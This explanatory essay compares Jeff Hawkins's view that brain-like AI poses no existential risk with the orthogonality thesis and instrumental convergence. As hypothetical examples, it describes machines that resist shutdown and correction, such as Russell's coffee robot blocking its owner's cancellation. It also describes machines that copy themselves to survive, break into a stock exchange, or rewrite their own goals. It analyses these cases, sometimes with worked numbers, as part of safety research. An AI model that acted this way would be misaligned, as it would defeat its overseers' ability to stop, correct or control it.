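# Jeff Hawkins on machine goals, compared with the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence

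## Hawkins's argument that intelligent machines are not an existential threat

Jeff Hawkins is an American engineer and neuroscientist who holds that a machine built on the principles of the human brain would pose no existential risk of its own, meaning no risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He co-founded the handheld-computer companies Palm and Handspring, and then Numenta, which applies neuroscience to machine intelligence. He now works on the Thousand Brains Project, an attempt to derive a new kind of AI from the workings of the cortex. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) sets out the project's design.

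Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, fear that a capable enough machine could pursue a harmful goal and resist correction. Hawkins thinks they fear this because they misunderstand what intelligence is. He made his argument in a 2021 book and defended it that summer on podcasts with the AI researcher Lex Fridman and the writer Sam Harris. Harris did not accept the argument.

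### The neocortex and the old brain

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins divides the brain into the neocortex (the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain) and the old brain, his name for the rest. He calls the neocortex "the organ of intelligence" and credits it with vision, language, mathematics and engineering. He places the drives and emotions in the old brain. According to Hawkins, a crocodile, which has no proper neocortex, can find its way around and care for its young but has nothing close to human intelligence.

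Hawkins thinks the function of the neocortex is to learn. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins* (2021), he defined intelligence as "the ability to learn a model of the world". A model in this sense is an internal representation of how things are arranged and behave, which its owner can use to predict and plan. An architect's model of a house similarly shows how far the garage is from the swimming pool before anyone has built either. Hawkins believes that the human neocortex contains about 150,000 small columns of tissue, that each column is a complete modelling system, and that the columns jointly identify what is in front of them through a kind of vote. In his account, they learn through movement, as the eye or finger travels over an object, and the same mechanism that models a coffee cup also models democracy or physics.

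In one of his illustrations in the book, the two parts work together to guide a hungry animal, with the neocortex supplying knowledge of routes to food and the old brain supplying the preference between them. The hunger arises in the old brain. The neocortex supplies two places where the animal has found food before, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live, but attaches no value to either route. The old brain associates tigers with danger, and when the field comes up, it releases chemicals that suppress the plan to go there.

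### The five premises

Hawkins does not lay his case out as a list, but it rests on five premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world.
2. Such a model, like a map, has no goals.
3. A machine therefore has only the motivations that its designers put in.
4. Designers will choose safe motivations and add safeguards.
5. A machine that went wrong all the same could not seize enough resources to prevent people from stopping it.

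The conclusion is that the machine itself creates no existential risk, whatever people may do with it.

Premise 1, the definition already given, limits the argument to machines that learn a structured model of the world as the cortex does. Hawkins does not include chatbots. In *AI will not destroy humanity*, an interview with Sima after ChatGPT's release, he said that they have learned only the statistics of text. His confidence about goals therefore rests on a design that he and his colleagues are still developing, and it does not automatically extend to systems that other companies train by other methods.

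Hawkins supports premise 2 by comparing the neocortex to a map. People can use a map to do good or harm, but "a map has no motivations on its own", he writes, and neither, he holds, does the neocortex. He told Fridman that a machine could model the world deeply and be indifferent to whether it was on, off or destroyed. In his view, the wish to live is an old product of evolution that has nothing to do with intelligence; the hummingbird in his garden cares about its offspring too. Fridman suggested that a sense of mortality might be useful to a system with things to accomplish, and that a machine might come to regard itself as an agent because doing so helped it make sense of the world. Hawkins answered that an intelligent machine could well be conscious, but that consciousness would not give it desires.

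The map analogy fits a stored model better than it fits the system that learns the model. According to Hawkins's own theory, a cortical system has to move in order to learn, so something must determine where it looks next. In the design that Clay and colleagues describe, every learning module (their counterpart of a cortical column) produces motor output, and any module can use its models to propose "goal-states", which are target conditions for the system to bring about. Other modules then break these into simpler goal-states, or the motor system acts on them directly. The working machine is therefore less inert than the analogy suggests, even before anyone has given it a job, though none of this amounts to a wish to survive.

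Premise 3 follows from premise 2 if only a designer can supply a motive. Hawkins said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the machine will have no desire to live "unless somehow we put it into that system". In his example, a very smart car would learn its owner's habits and much else about the world, but it would not wake up one day tired of driving. He denied that this was a hunch, saying that he understood the mechanism well enough to know what it could and could not do, just as the builder of a computer knows that no program will add a register (a small storage unit in the processor) to the hardware. This comparison does not fully support his claim, because a goal is more like a program than a register, and he went on to say that the builder of a computer cannot predict what people will do with it and that they may even write viruses.

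Premise 3 is a claim about where an intelligent machine's goals come from. Hawkins accepts that the machines he hopes to see will have goals, or behave as if they did. On the podcast, he allowed that a neocortex without motivation might be useless, and he said that a complete system needs a physical or virtual body, goals, and some notion of what to avoid. His book describes a team of robotic construction workers on Mars, which would need goals to do their work.

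Premise 4 concerns engineers, whom Hawkins expects to build in protective behaviours, as carmakers already do with automatic brakes. He also addresses the fear of goal misalignment, that a machine will pursue a goal other than the one people want. He describes this as the problem of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which the machine accepts a first request, then treats the order to stop as an obstacle to completing it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes this possibility seriously, but Hawkins finds it hard to believe. He writes that we have to "go out of our way to design in motivations", and asks why anyone would design a machine that obeyed one request and ignored all the others.

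According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a newsletter essay on Sam Harris' *The Future of Intelligence* (2021), Harris argued that machines will compute so much faster than people think that their makers will lose track of what goes on inside them, and that this must create countless ways to stumble into danger. Hawkins replied that people who worry about this confuse intelligent machines with humans and with how humans have treated animals and one another. He said people could put bad things into computers, just as they could make bad cars, but they don't. The essay objects that every culture believes this of itself until its norms break down. The objection is fair, but it concerns the character of designers, whereas Harris's worry also covers careful designers who fail to foresee what their machines will do, a case Hawkins's answer does not address.

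Premise 5, the last, is a fallback in case a machine does refuse to stop. Hawkins argues that to get its way, the machine would need control of most of the world's communications, production and transport, and that no sensible society would hand these over. A machine put in charge of nuclear weapons might try blackmail, but people already guard against human blackmailers by requiring more than one person to launch a missile. When he and Fridman discussed how hard it would be to kill off the human race, Hawkins went further and said that AI systems would never try. Premise 5 concerns how people run the world's infrastructure, so his knowledge of the brain doesn't support it and it needs other evidence.

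### What Hawkins concedes

Hawkins disagrees with people who worry about AI on only one claim, that an AI system could create an existential risk by itself. He told Fridman that "AI is a dangerous technology", perhaps an especially dangerous one, and that he was "totally worried" about it. In his view, people can apply it badly or without understanding the consequences, and bad actors can misuse it on purpose, so society has to regulate it and stay vigilant. In the interview with Sima, he named misinformation and warfare as the obvious problems. He told Harris that he thinks about the risks a lot because he does not want to do something stupid.

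Under that restriction, if a terrorist gave a machine a murderous goal, Hawkins would attribute the result to the terrorist. He can do so consistently, even though premise 4 would then be false because not every designer would have chosen a safe goal. But his conclusion is then about who is to blame, and it offers little reassurance to anyone who wants to know how likely the catastrophe is.

The danger Hawkins takes most seriously is self-replication. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that almost all the existential risks people can control revolve around it. An engineered virus, he said, could wipe out humanity without any intelligence, and nobody should ever build a self-replicating machine. He thought that people confuse intelligence with replication, and that intelligence itself carried no risk. He also doubted that engineers would build self-replicating machines within a hundred years,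 because a factory that builds factories would have to mine its own materials and find its own energy. That is a reason to worry less about robots, but it doesn't apply to software, because a program can copy itself without mining anything. Hawkins had himself mentioned replication in the virtual world as a danger a few minutes earlier.

His view does not seem to have changed. Asked after ChatGPT's release whether AI threatened human survival, he told Sima that he saw no direct existential risk and referred readers to his book. The 2024 design paper is a plan for building the machines he had described, including learned models that a system can use to alter the world and achieve goals. In a later interview, Life With Machines' *AI Isn't Intelligent*, he dismissed deep learning as pattern matching and predicted that brain-based AI would eventually surpass human intelligence. Another interview,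 The Trajectory's *Jeff Hawkins*, was about an AI that would preserve human knowledge and outlive humanity, a theme he had already raised in 2021. He would probably not propose such machines as heirs if he had come to fear them, and he does not retract any of the five premises in these later statements.

### The neuroscientists' objection

Neuroscientists object most to Hawkins's division between a new brain that thinks and an old brain that wants. It resembles the "triune brain" theory, in which newer layers of brain sit on top of a reptilian core, and which the field has largely abandoned. The neocortex is not wholly new to mammals. It is closely related to the pallium, a region that birds and reptiles also have, and which the neuroscientist Paul Cisek traces back to the earliest proto-brains. The researcher Tegan McCaslin compared the bird pallium with the primate neocortex and found no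 obvious difference in intelligence for a given number of neurons. The thalamus, hippocampus, basal ganglia and cerebellum also contribute to thought, yet Hawkins assigns all of them to the old brain.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who took up brain-like AI partly because of Hawkins, accepts these corrections but still thinks Hawkins is right in spirit. He divides the brain by function instead of evolutionary age. One part is a learning subsystem that starts from scratch, so it is useless to the animal at birth and becomes useful with experience. It includes the neocortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, and parts of the basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum. The other part steers, and includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Byrnes's *new version of intro to brain like agi safety* traces all human motivations, including kindness, to these evolved steering mechanisms.

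This repair weakens Hawkins's argument somewhat, because an engineer who wants to copy human intelligence cannot copy only the neocortex. Byrnes thinks that the basal ganglia help to store which thoughts the brain has come to value. A learner that includes them already contains some record of what it values, so its knowledge is harder to separate from its preferences than Hawkins's comparison of the neocortex to a napkin implies.

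The dispute over goals remains, though, because it doesn't depend on which tissue evolved first. Hawkins and Byrnes both describe a general learner that starts without goals of its own, and both add a separate steering part that makes some outcomes count as good. Premises 2 and 3 can be restated in Byrnes's terms with little change in meaning. Hawkins finds the separation reassuring, but Byrnes is more pessimistic because engineers could replace the steering part with something quite unlike the human one. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, he expects that brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with a human's range of mental abilities) will probably have "radically nonhuman motivations".

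### Final goals and subgoals

How much premise 3 covers depends on the distinction between final goals and subgoals, which Hawkins does not draw sharply. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A subgoal, or instrumental goal, is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Suppose a woman wants to see her sister, who lives in another city, so she buys a train ticket and sets an alarm. If her sister arrives the night before, the woman will no longer care about the ticket or the alarm, but she will still be glad to see her sister. Seeing her sister was the final goal, and buying the ticket and setting the alarm were subgoals.

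Premise 3 is most plausible when applied to final goals. Even the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has warned about intelligent machines, denies that intelligence determines what an agent ultimately wants. But an agent can derive subgoals from its final goal and its knowledge. A person who wants to travel and knows how trains work will want a ticket without anyone giving her that goal. Hawkins leaves room for this when he writes that a model, like a map, can show its user how to achieve something. In his story of the hungry animal, the old brain supplies the hunger, and the neocortex comes up with the subgoal of going to the river.

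## The orthogonality thesis: where Hawkins agrees and where he departs

In Hawkins's story of the hungry animal, the knowledge of where food is and the desire to eat come from different parts of the brain. Nick Bostrom turned a similar separation into a general claim about minds, which he called the orthogonality thesis, but he took it as a warning. Hawkins and Bostrom agree more than their conclusions suggest, mostly on premises 1 and 2.

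### What the thesis claims

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A machine could have a great deal of that skill even if its only final goal were to count the grains of sand on one island or to make as many paperclips as possible.

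The phrase "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a machine whose main goal was to be stupid, and which could alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long. The words "possible agents" restrict the thesis much more. It is about which agents could exist, not which goals the machines people actually build are likely to have, and it does not cover subgoals. Bostrom adds in a note that even engineers who knew how to build a superintelligent machine might find it hard to give it a goal that respects people.

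The idea predates its name. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, finds it implicit in a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Its philosophical roots go back to David Hume, who held in the eighteenth century that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. On his view, a woman who learns that a bridge is about to collapse turns back only because she already wants to live. Hawkins reasoned the same way on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he denied that a machine would ever think "I understand the world, therefore I care to live".

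Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume were wrong and some beliefs could motivate by themselves. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

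### Three claims about intelligence and goals

It is easy to run together three claims about how intelligence relates to goals:

- Orthogonality: any level of intelligence can go with any final goal.
- Goal-free intelligence: intelligence can exist with no final goal at all.
- Moral improvement: greater intelligence brings better goals.

Bostrom asserts orthogonality and rejects the idea that greater intelligence brings moral improvement. Hawkins asserts that intelligence can exist without goals, which is premise 2. He also comes close to orthogonality when he writes that an aggressive old brain will use the neocortex's model for aggression and a benevolent one will use it for benevolent ends. He does not say that every goal could accompany every degree of intelligence, but it is hard to see which goals he would exclude.

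The orthogonality thesis does not imply that a system can be intelligent without goals, or vice versa. Bostrom's thesis covers only agents that pursue goals, so it does not apply to a system without one. Part of the difference comes from the definitions. Hawkins counts the ability to learn a model as intelligence, whereas Bostrom also requires skill in choosing means to an end. A system needs an end before it can choose means, but a user can supply it, as when a driver types a destination into a navigation program.

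Hawkins's map has no goal, however detailed it is, but it does not learn either. In *Ethics of AI Research*, a member of Numenta's forum considered the harder case of a system that learns. In the story, a developer gives a simulated construction robot a synthetic neocortex and nothing else, and it lies motionless on a virtual Mars for years. The developer then adds random movements so that the robot can learn about its body, and later gives it tools and a billion years to practice. It learns every skill it needs to build a habitat, but still only writhes on the ground. Another member objected that an intelligence without values is incoherent, because a learner needs a reward to guide it and the environment partly shapes that reward. The story does skip over this difficulty, since a robot moving at random would have no hope of learning engineering in a reasonable time. It makes goal-free intelligence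 conceivable, but leaves open whether anyone could build a useful version.

Chess programs bear more directly on orthogonality. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) use them as an illustration in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, because the programs differ in strength but share the same goal. A programmer could also reverse the scoring, so that a strong program searched for losing moves as skilfully as it had for winning ones. Chess programs have become far stronger without changing their goal, but this is only weak evidence against the idea that greater intelligence brings moral improvement, because a program limited to chess has no information that might lead it to a better goal.

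Byrnes has an example without that limitation. He imagines a company that puts a machine in charge and, under pressure from its shareholders' lawyers, makes a higher share price the only measure of success. The machine makes good business decisions for a year or two, but it keeps learning and works out how to break into the stock exchange's computers and set the price to infinity. It may fully understand that the shareholders wanted a healthy company, but that gives it no reason to stop, because its goal doesn't include what they wanted. A made-up case cannot establish how a real machine would behave, but because this one is coherent, it shows that competence need not correct a bad goal.

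### Opposite lessons from the same separation

Bostrom agrees with Hawkins that people wrongly expect intelligent machines to resemble humans. He opens his paper by warning against this, using Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which bug-eyed monsters carry off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would find them attractive. Hawkins is reassured that a machine need not share our wish to survive, but Bostrom points out that it need not share our concern for others either.

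From there, Hawkins infers that designers are free to choose safe goals, because intelligence brings none with it. Bostrom instead infers that no level of intelligence guarantees safe goals.

Hawkins's lesson also depends on designers being able to build the goal they choose into a machine. Even if a machine could have any goal, it doesn't follow that designers can give it the one they want. Bostrom accepts that if they can make a machine stably pursue the goal they intend, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. But he treats how to do this as a problem still to solve, and he thinks a goal such as counting sand would be easier to build in than human values. He may well be right, but that claim about engineering does not follow from the orthogonality thesis.

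Bostrom's lesson does follow in a modest form. If a brilliant agent with terrible goals is possible, then intelligence alone does not rule one out. But the lesson needs more support as a forecast about real machines. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that sliding from this theoretical possibility to a stronger claim exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. That criticism is fair against anyone who cites orthogonality by itself as evidence of danger, because engineers do not pick goals at random. The chance of a bad goal depends on what they try to build and how well their methods work.

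### Whether knowledge corrects a bad goal

A member of Numenta's forum gave another reason not to worry in *Numenta Research Meeting* (2020), a discussion of one of the company's research meetings. The member argued that a machine is an AGI only if it can attempt everything a person can, such as fixing a leaking bathroom tap without being told which tap leaks. It would have to know about washers, credit cards and queues, and how to ask politely for directions to the hardware store. According to the member, a machine that knew this much could reconsider harmful subgoals, and it would test a potentially lethal plan in simulation first, much as people test drugs before selling them.

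This is partly right. Knowledge corrects plans that would fail by the machine's own standard and prevents harm caused by ignorance, such as a flooded bathroom. But some plans succeed by that standard and still harm people. The machine in charge of the share price could run a thousand simulations and learn only that the break-in works. We can expect it to drop the plan only if understanding a harm makes an agent want to avoid it. That is the moral improvement claim again, so Hawkins cannot use this defence without giving up premise 2.

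Byrnes replied in the discussion that a machine could have a single all-consuming goal and still build a broad, growing model of the world, because understanding the world would help it reach the goal. Someone consumed by the wish to understand the brain and build intelligent machines, he wrote, might still need to learn about venture capital, management and nutrition. He called this "a totally random example", apparently joking about Hawkins, whose company ran the forum. He also thought the worry about AI would still apply even if no machine ever had just one goal.

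Hawkins seems to contradict premise 2 when writing about humanity's future. In passages collected in Goodreads' *A Thousand Brains Quotes*, he calls the old brain "an ignorant brute" and asks whether people should go on obeying their biological past or "embrace our newly emerged intelligence". He writes that a future designed in the interest of knowledge has "both direction and end goals". Yet if the neocortex has no goals, embracing it cannot give anyone a direction. Perhaps he means only that people already value knowledge and should act on that value more consistently. Taken literally, the passages imply that intelligence is a source of better goals, and a machine that acquired goals this way would have motivations its designers never gave it.

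### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon think that the standard case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI, which would far exceed people in almost every field, is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but say that the first concerns general intelligence, meaning human intelligence and more of it, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching whatever goal one has. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion that AI poses an existential risk does not follow from them.

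Müller and Cannon also argue that no single meaning of "intelligence" works for both claims. People can step back from a task and ask what it is for. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. People also sometimes revise their goals on ethical grounds, and if a machine with general intelligence can do the same, orthogonality becomes doubtful. If intelligence is purely instrumental, the existential risk becomes doubtful instead. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games better than any human, poses no such risk because it has no information about anything beyond the game. A dangerous successor would need thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think this could not also think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They accept that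 instrumental AI could still do very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would decide whether to preserve ecosystems instead according to which choice leads to more paperclips, so it would usually keep its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy the paperclip maker, but promises a huge number of paperclips if it changes its goal. The paperclip maker agrees because this leads to more paperclips.

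He answers the question about Go by distinguishing the ability to consider a statement from the willingness to accept it. A superintelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese and will conclude that it is not. If "better" means nothing to a machine except "wins more games of Go", it will likewise reject the statement that keeping a promise is better than breaking one when both lead to the same number of wins.

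This works for a machine with one clear final goal by which it judges everything else. Häggström regards such rigidity as clear thinking and suggests that people are more flexible because they are confused about what they want. A machine modelled on the human brain might be confused in the same way. Byrnes thinks the basal ganglia help the brain store values as a mass of learned preferences. If the machine stored its values like this, reflection could bring some of those preferences into conflict and change them, for better or worse.

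Häggström admits that moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, could defeat his argument. But for a machine to become good just by becoming intelligent, such truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and learning them would have to compel it to act. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* puts the odds of moral realism at about 85%, but that figure covers only the first condition. Bostrom thinks his thesis could hold even if there are self-motivating moral facts, because an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability it needs to grasp them.

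Objective morality might not favour people either. Müller and Cannon say that some arguments support human extinction as the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligent being might accept them. Their criticism of the case for existential risk is therefore of limited use to Hawkins. It depends on a machine that can revise its goals by thinking about them, and such a machine could also revise the safe goals its designers chose.

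## Instrumental convergence: subgoals that follow from a given goal

Premise 3 is that a machine has only the motivations its designers put in. If designers give a machine exactly the goal they chose, this would be true of its final goal but could still be false of its subgoals, because the machine works those out for itself. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to arrive at some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. If that is right, a designer could choose a harmless goal and still end up with a machine that resists being switched off.

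### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any advanced goal-seeking system would protect its goals from change, protect itself from harm and try to acquire resources. In an earlier post, *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), he defined "drives" as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Hawkins, by contrast, thinks machines will have motivations only if designers make a deliberate effort to add them.

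Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it should try to stay on. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro says his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this reasoning, though some people at his lectures stood up red in the face to dispute it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot would also benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors. The robot doesn't need to fear death or love money to have these subgoals, so the argument is compatible with premise 2, that a model of the world has no goals of its own.

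Bostrom's 2012 paper lists five convergent subgoals: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He argues that attaining these would help agents with a wide range of goals, in a wide range of situations. From this he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His philosophical critics mostly attack that inference.

### The coffee-fetching robot

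The best-known example, from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), is a robot told to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off. It also has a reason to stop its owner from giving it a different order, because then it might not fetch the coffee.

Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and everything else is worth 0. The owner will cancel the order with probability 0.2, and the robot will drop the errand if it hears the cancellation, so listening is worth 0.8 on average. If the robot blocks its own hearing, it is sure to fetch the coffee. Subtracting 0.01 for the effort leaves 0.99, which is more than 0.8, so the robot blocks its hearing. It would do the same whenever the probability of a cancellation was greater than the deduction for effort, so a 2% chance would be enough.

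The robot's designers could add a penalty for blocking. Any penalty above 0.19 reverses the choice, but this threshold depends on the circumstances. If the owner had a 50% chance of cancelling, the penalty would have to exceed 0.49. The penalty also applies only to blocking, so the robot might find another way to avoid hearing from its owner.

It works better to give the robot the goal of doing what its owner currently wants. If it listens, it does the right thing whether or not she cancels, which is worth 1. If it blocks, it brings coffee regardless and is right only 80% of the time, which is worth 0.79 after the 0.01 penalty for blocking.

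| Robot's goal | Listening | Blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coffee | 0.80 | 0.99 | Block |
| Fetch the coffee, with a penalty of 0.30 for blocking | 0.80 | 0.69 | Listen |
| Do what the owner currently wants | 1.00 | 0.79 | Listen |

So the subgoal of avoiding new orders depends on which goal the machine is given. Hawkins can fairly point out that designers choose the goal, but they would have to get it right. A robot that took every cancellation for a slip of the tongue would be back at 0.80 and 0.99, because it would believe that its owner still wanted coffee. Byrnes agrees that a goal of this kind would plausibly lead a machine to respect its off-switch, but he says nobody has worked out exactly how to specify one. It also matters whose wishes count. At a Numenta meeting about Russell's book, Hawkins's colleague Subutai Ahmad said that a machine that obeyed any random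 person would be very dangerous.

### Why a machine would ignore the second request

Hawkins gave his own view of the book at that meeting, in August 2020, and Byrnes quoted his remarks on the company's forum. Hawkins asked why a machine given one objective and then another would ignore the new one and carry on with the first, a question he later repeated in his own book. He said that he too might pursue something aggressively, but would say OK if someone asked him to stop.

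Byrnes replied that a machine would certainly follow its new objective once it had one. The danger comes earlier, when the machine still has its old objective and can predict the change. It evaluates the new order by the old objective, so an order that ends the original task is bad. He compares this to a novelist halfway through a masterpiece, who would not want to die before finishing it and would be just as unwilling to have brain surgery that removed the desire to write.

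This answers Hawkins's question, because a machine will ignore later requests if its goal makes no allowance for them, even if nobody designed it to ignore them. In Hawkins's own example, he would stop when asked because he already cares about other things, such as getting on with people, but a robot whose only goal is coffee has no such reason to stop.

Hawkins paraphrased Russell as saying that a machine with an objective will always find a way to prevent people from stopping it. Byrnes thought this version of the claim was too strong, because the machine would also need foresight, awareness of itself and its surroundings, and the ability to reason across different subjects. Hawkins wants to build machines with a broad model of the world, and they would be much more likely than a chess program to meet these conditions.

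In *Numenta Research Meeting*, Byrnes suggests that programmers would give a capable machine such a narrow goal because a single goal makes progress easy to measure, which helps them beat benchmarks and publish papers. Or they may have built the machine for one purpose, such as finding a more efficient solar cell. Single-minded pursuit is probably the best way to find one, but only until the machine is clever enough to take control of its off-switch. A struggling startup might not notice when the machine reaches that point, or might not want to slow down.

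Byrnes also describes how a machine with mixed goals could become single-minded. When he reads about farmers confining pregnant pigs in crates, he resolves not to eat pork, but the resolve fades and he eats it again. If he could edit his own brain, he might make the resolve permanent and delete whatever competed with it. A machine with that power might repeatedly strengthen one goal until it became an extremist. Byrnes admits that the machine might instead foresee this and leave its goals alone.

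On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hawkins accepted that an intelligent machine might sometimes ignore a command, as a car does when it brakes to avoid a crash. He said the worrying case would be a machine that ignored commands because it had come up with goals for its own purposes and did not care about ours. The coffee robot fits neither description. Its only purpose is the one its owner gave it, and it ignores her to carry that purpose out.

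### Self-replication as a subgoal

Hawkins thinks a machine will replicate itself only if someone deliberately designs it to. But a machine could also copy itself as a way to achieve another goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* explains that the loss of any one copy matters less if many are pursuing the same goal. The copies would do best to spread out, and each would still try to protect itself, because it could be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

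Suppose, as a variation on the coffee example, that a program has an 80% chance of surviving long enough to finish its task. If it makes one copy, and the two face independent risks, the chance that at least one survives rises to 96%. Copying is worthwhile if this gain of 16 percentage points outweighs its drawbacks. The program needs no built-in urge to reproduce and no evolutionary history for copying to be useful. It does need information that copying is possible and the access to do it, and its designers can try to deny it that access. They can also give it a goal that counts unauthorised copying as a failure. Hawkins's advice never to build a self-replicating system is sound, but designers can't follow it just by leaving replication out of the system's goals.

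### Useful things that an agent won't pursue

The examples so far concern machines with one simple goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that most agents have several goals, and that an agent may decline to pursue something useful. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent that seeks some power, as people do when they want a salary, also need not seek enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is what the case for existential risk requires.

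The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that pursuing a useful thing has downsides. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. He imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would delay the delivery.

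This is almost the same errand as Russell's, but the machine behaves well because nobody is about to cancel the milk. If someone were, and the machine could easily prevent it, the reasoning from the coffee example would apply again. Thorstad and Gallow are right that we can't predict what an agent will do from usefulness alone, and their objections count heavily against a general forecast that machines will seize power. Premise 3 is still doubtful, because one foreseeable situation in which a chosen goal leads to an unchosen subgoal is enough to refute it.

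### What follows if the goal is unknown

A more ambitious approach is to predict what a machine will do when we know almost nothing about its goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a theorem of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an environment as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and study policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. They shuffle the rewards among the states and count how often each action is part of the best possible policy.

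In a simplified case, a robot can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in one of two rooms. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutting down is best in two of them, and staying on is best in four. Turner and colleagues define power as the average value an agent can obtain across many reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down for good can expect 1/2, while one that can choose between the two rooms can expect 2/3. They conclude that the best policies tend to avoid shutdown in many environments.

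The proof is about optimal behaviour, which trained machines seldom achieve in complicated environments, and it counts every arrangement of rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They also say they do not yet understand when seeking power in their sense would disempower anyone else, and their suggestion that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture.

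Thorstad's best objection is to the counting of states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that the agent will tend to go there. With ten such states and two rooms, the highest reward would fall in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. Either designers have an easy way to retire a dangerous machine, or a sensible machine would treat all these states as much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. Thorstad also points out that there are many more ways to wrong an old lady than to help her across the street, but this does not make a decent person likely to rob her. The theorem leaves out what matters, which is how the agent came to have its values.

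Gallow starts from similar ignorance, assigning a machine's desires at random, and finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. In a one-off choice between two acts, the machine is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow does find biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards preserving the machine's desires, and towards acts that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, new technology or resources. The biases can also conflict, since an act that opens up more choices may leave more to chance, and Gallow has said that he doesn't know which would be stronger in a given case. The result for one-off choices is weaker evidence than it looks, because the usual reason to gather resources is to use them later. But his work does undercut Bostrom's list as a set of safe predictions, while supporting the item most relevant to the coffee robot,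 the preservation of its goal.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney defends a modest version of convergence. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, it can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose one option over another if it offers everything the other does and something extra. Survival roughly fits this description, because a surviving agent could stay inactive, as a destroyed one must, or it could act.

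But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank them all in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome but one is certain to get an outcome it likes with the first option, and has a 5/6 chance with the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it with the first option and a 1/2 chance with the second. Neither option is simply more powerful, and we can't predict the choice without knowing something about what the agent likes.

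An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. Tarsney expects convergence to be much less useful for prediction in a world of many competing powers, where grabbing for more is risky. Premise 5 is therefore important, because Hawkins argues there that no sensible society would let a machine get so much control. Tarsney also leaves open whether real machines' goals will be close to random. Hawkins can reasonably reply that they won't be, because engineers choose them for a purpose. But this reply works only against arguments that assume we don't know the machine's goal. In the coffee example we know the goal exactly, and the robot still blocks its hearing.

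### Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

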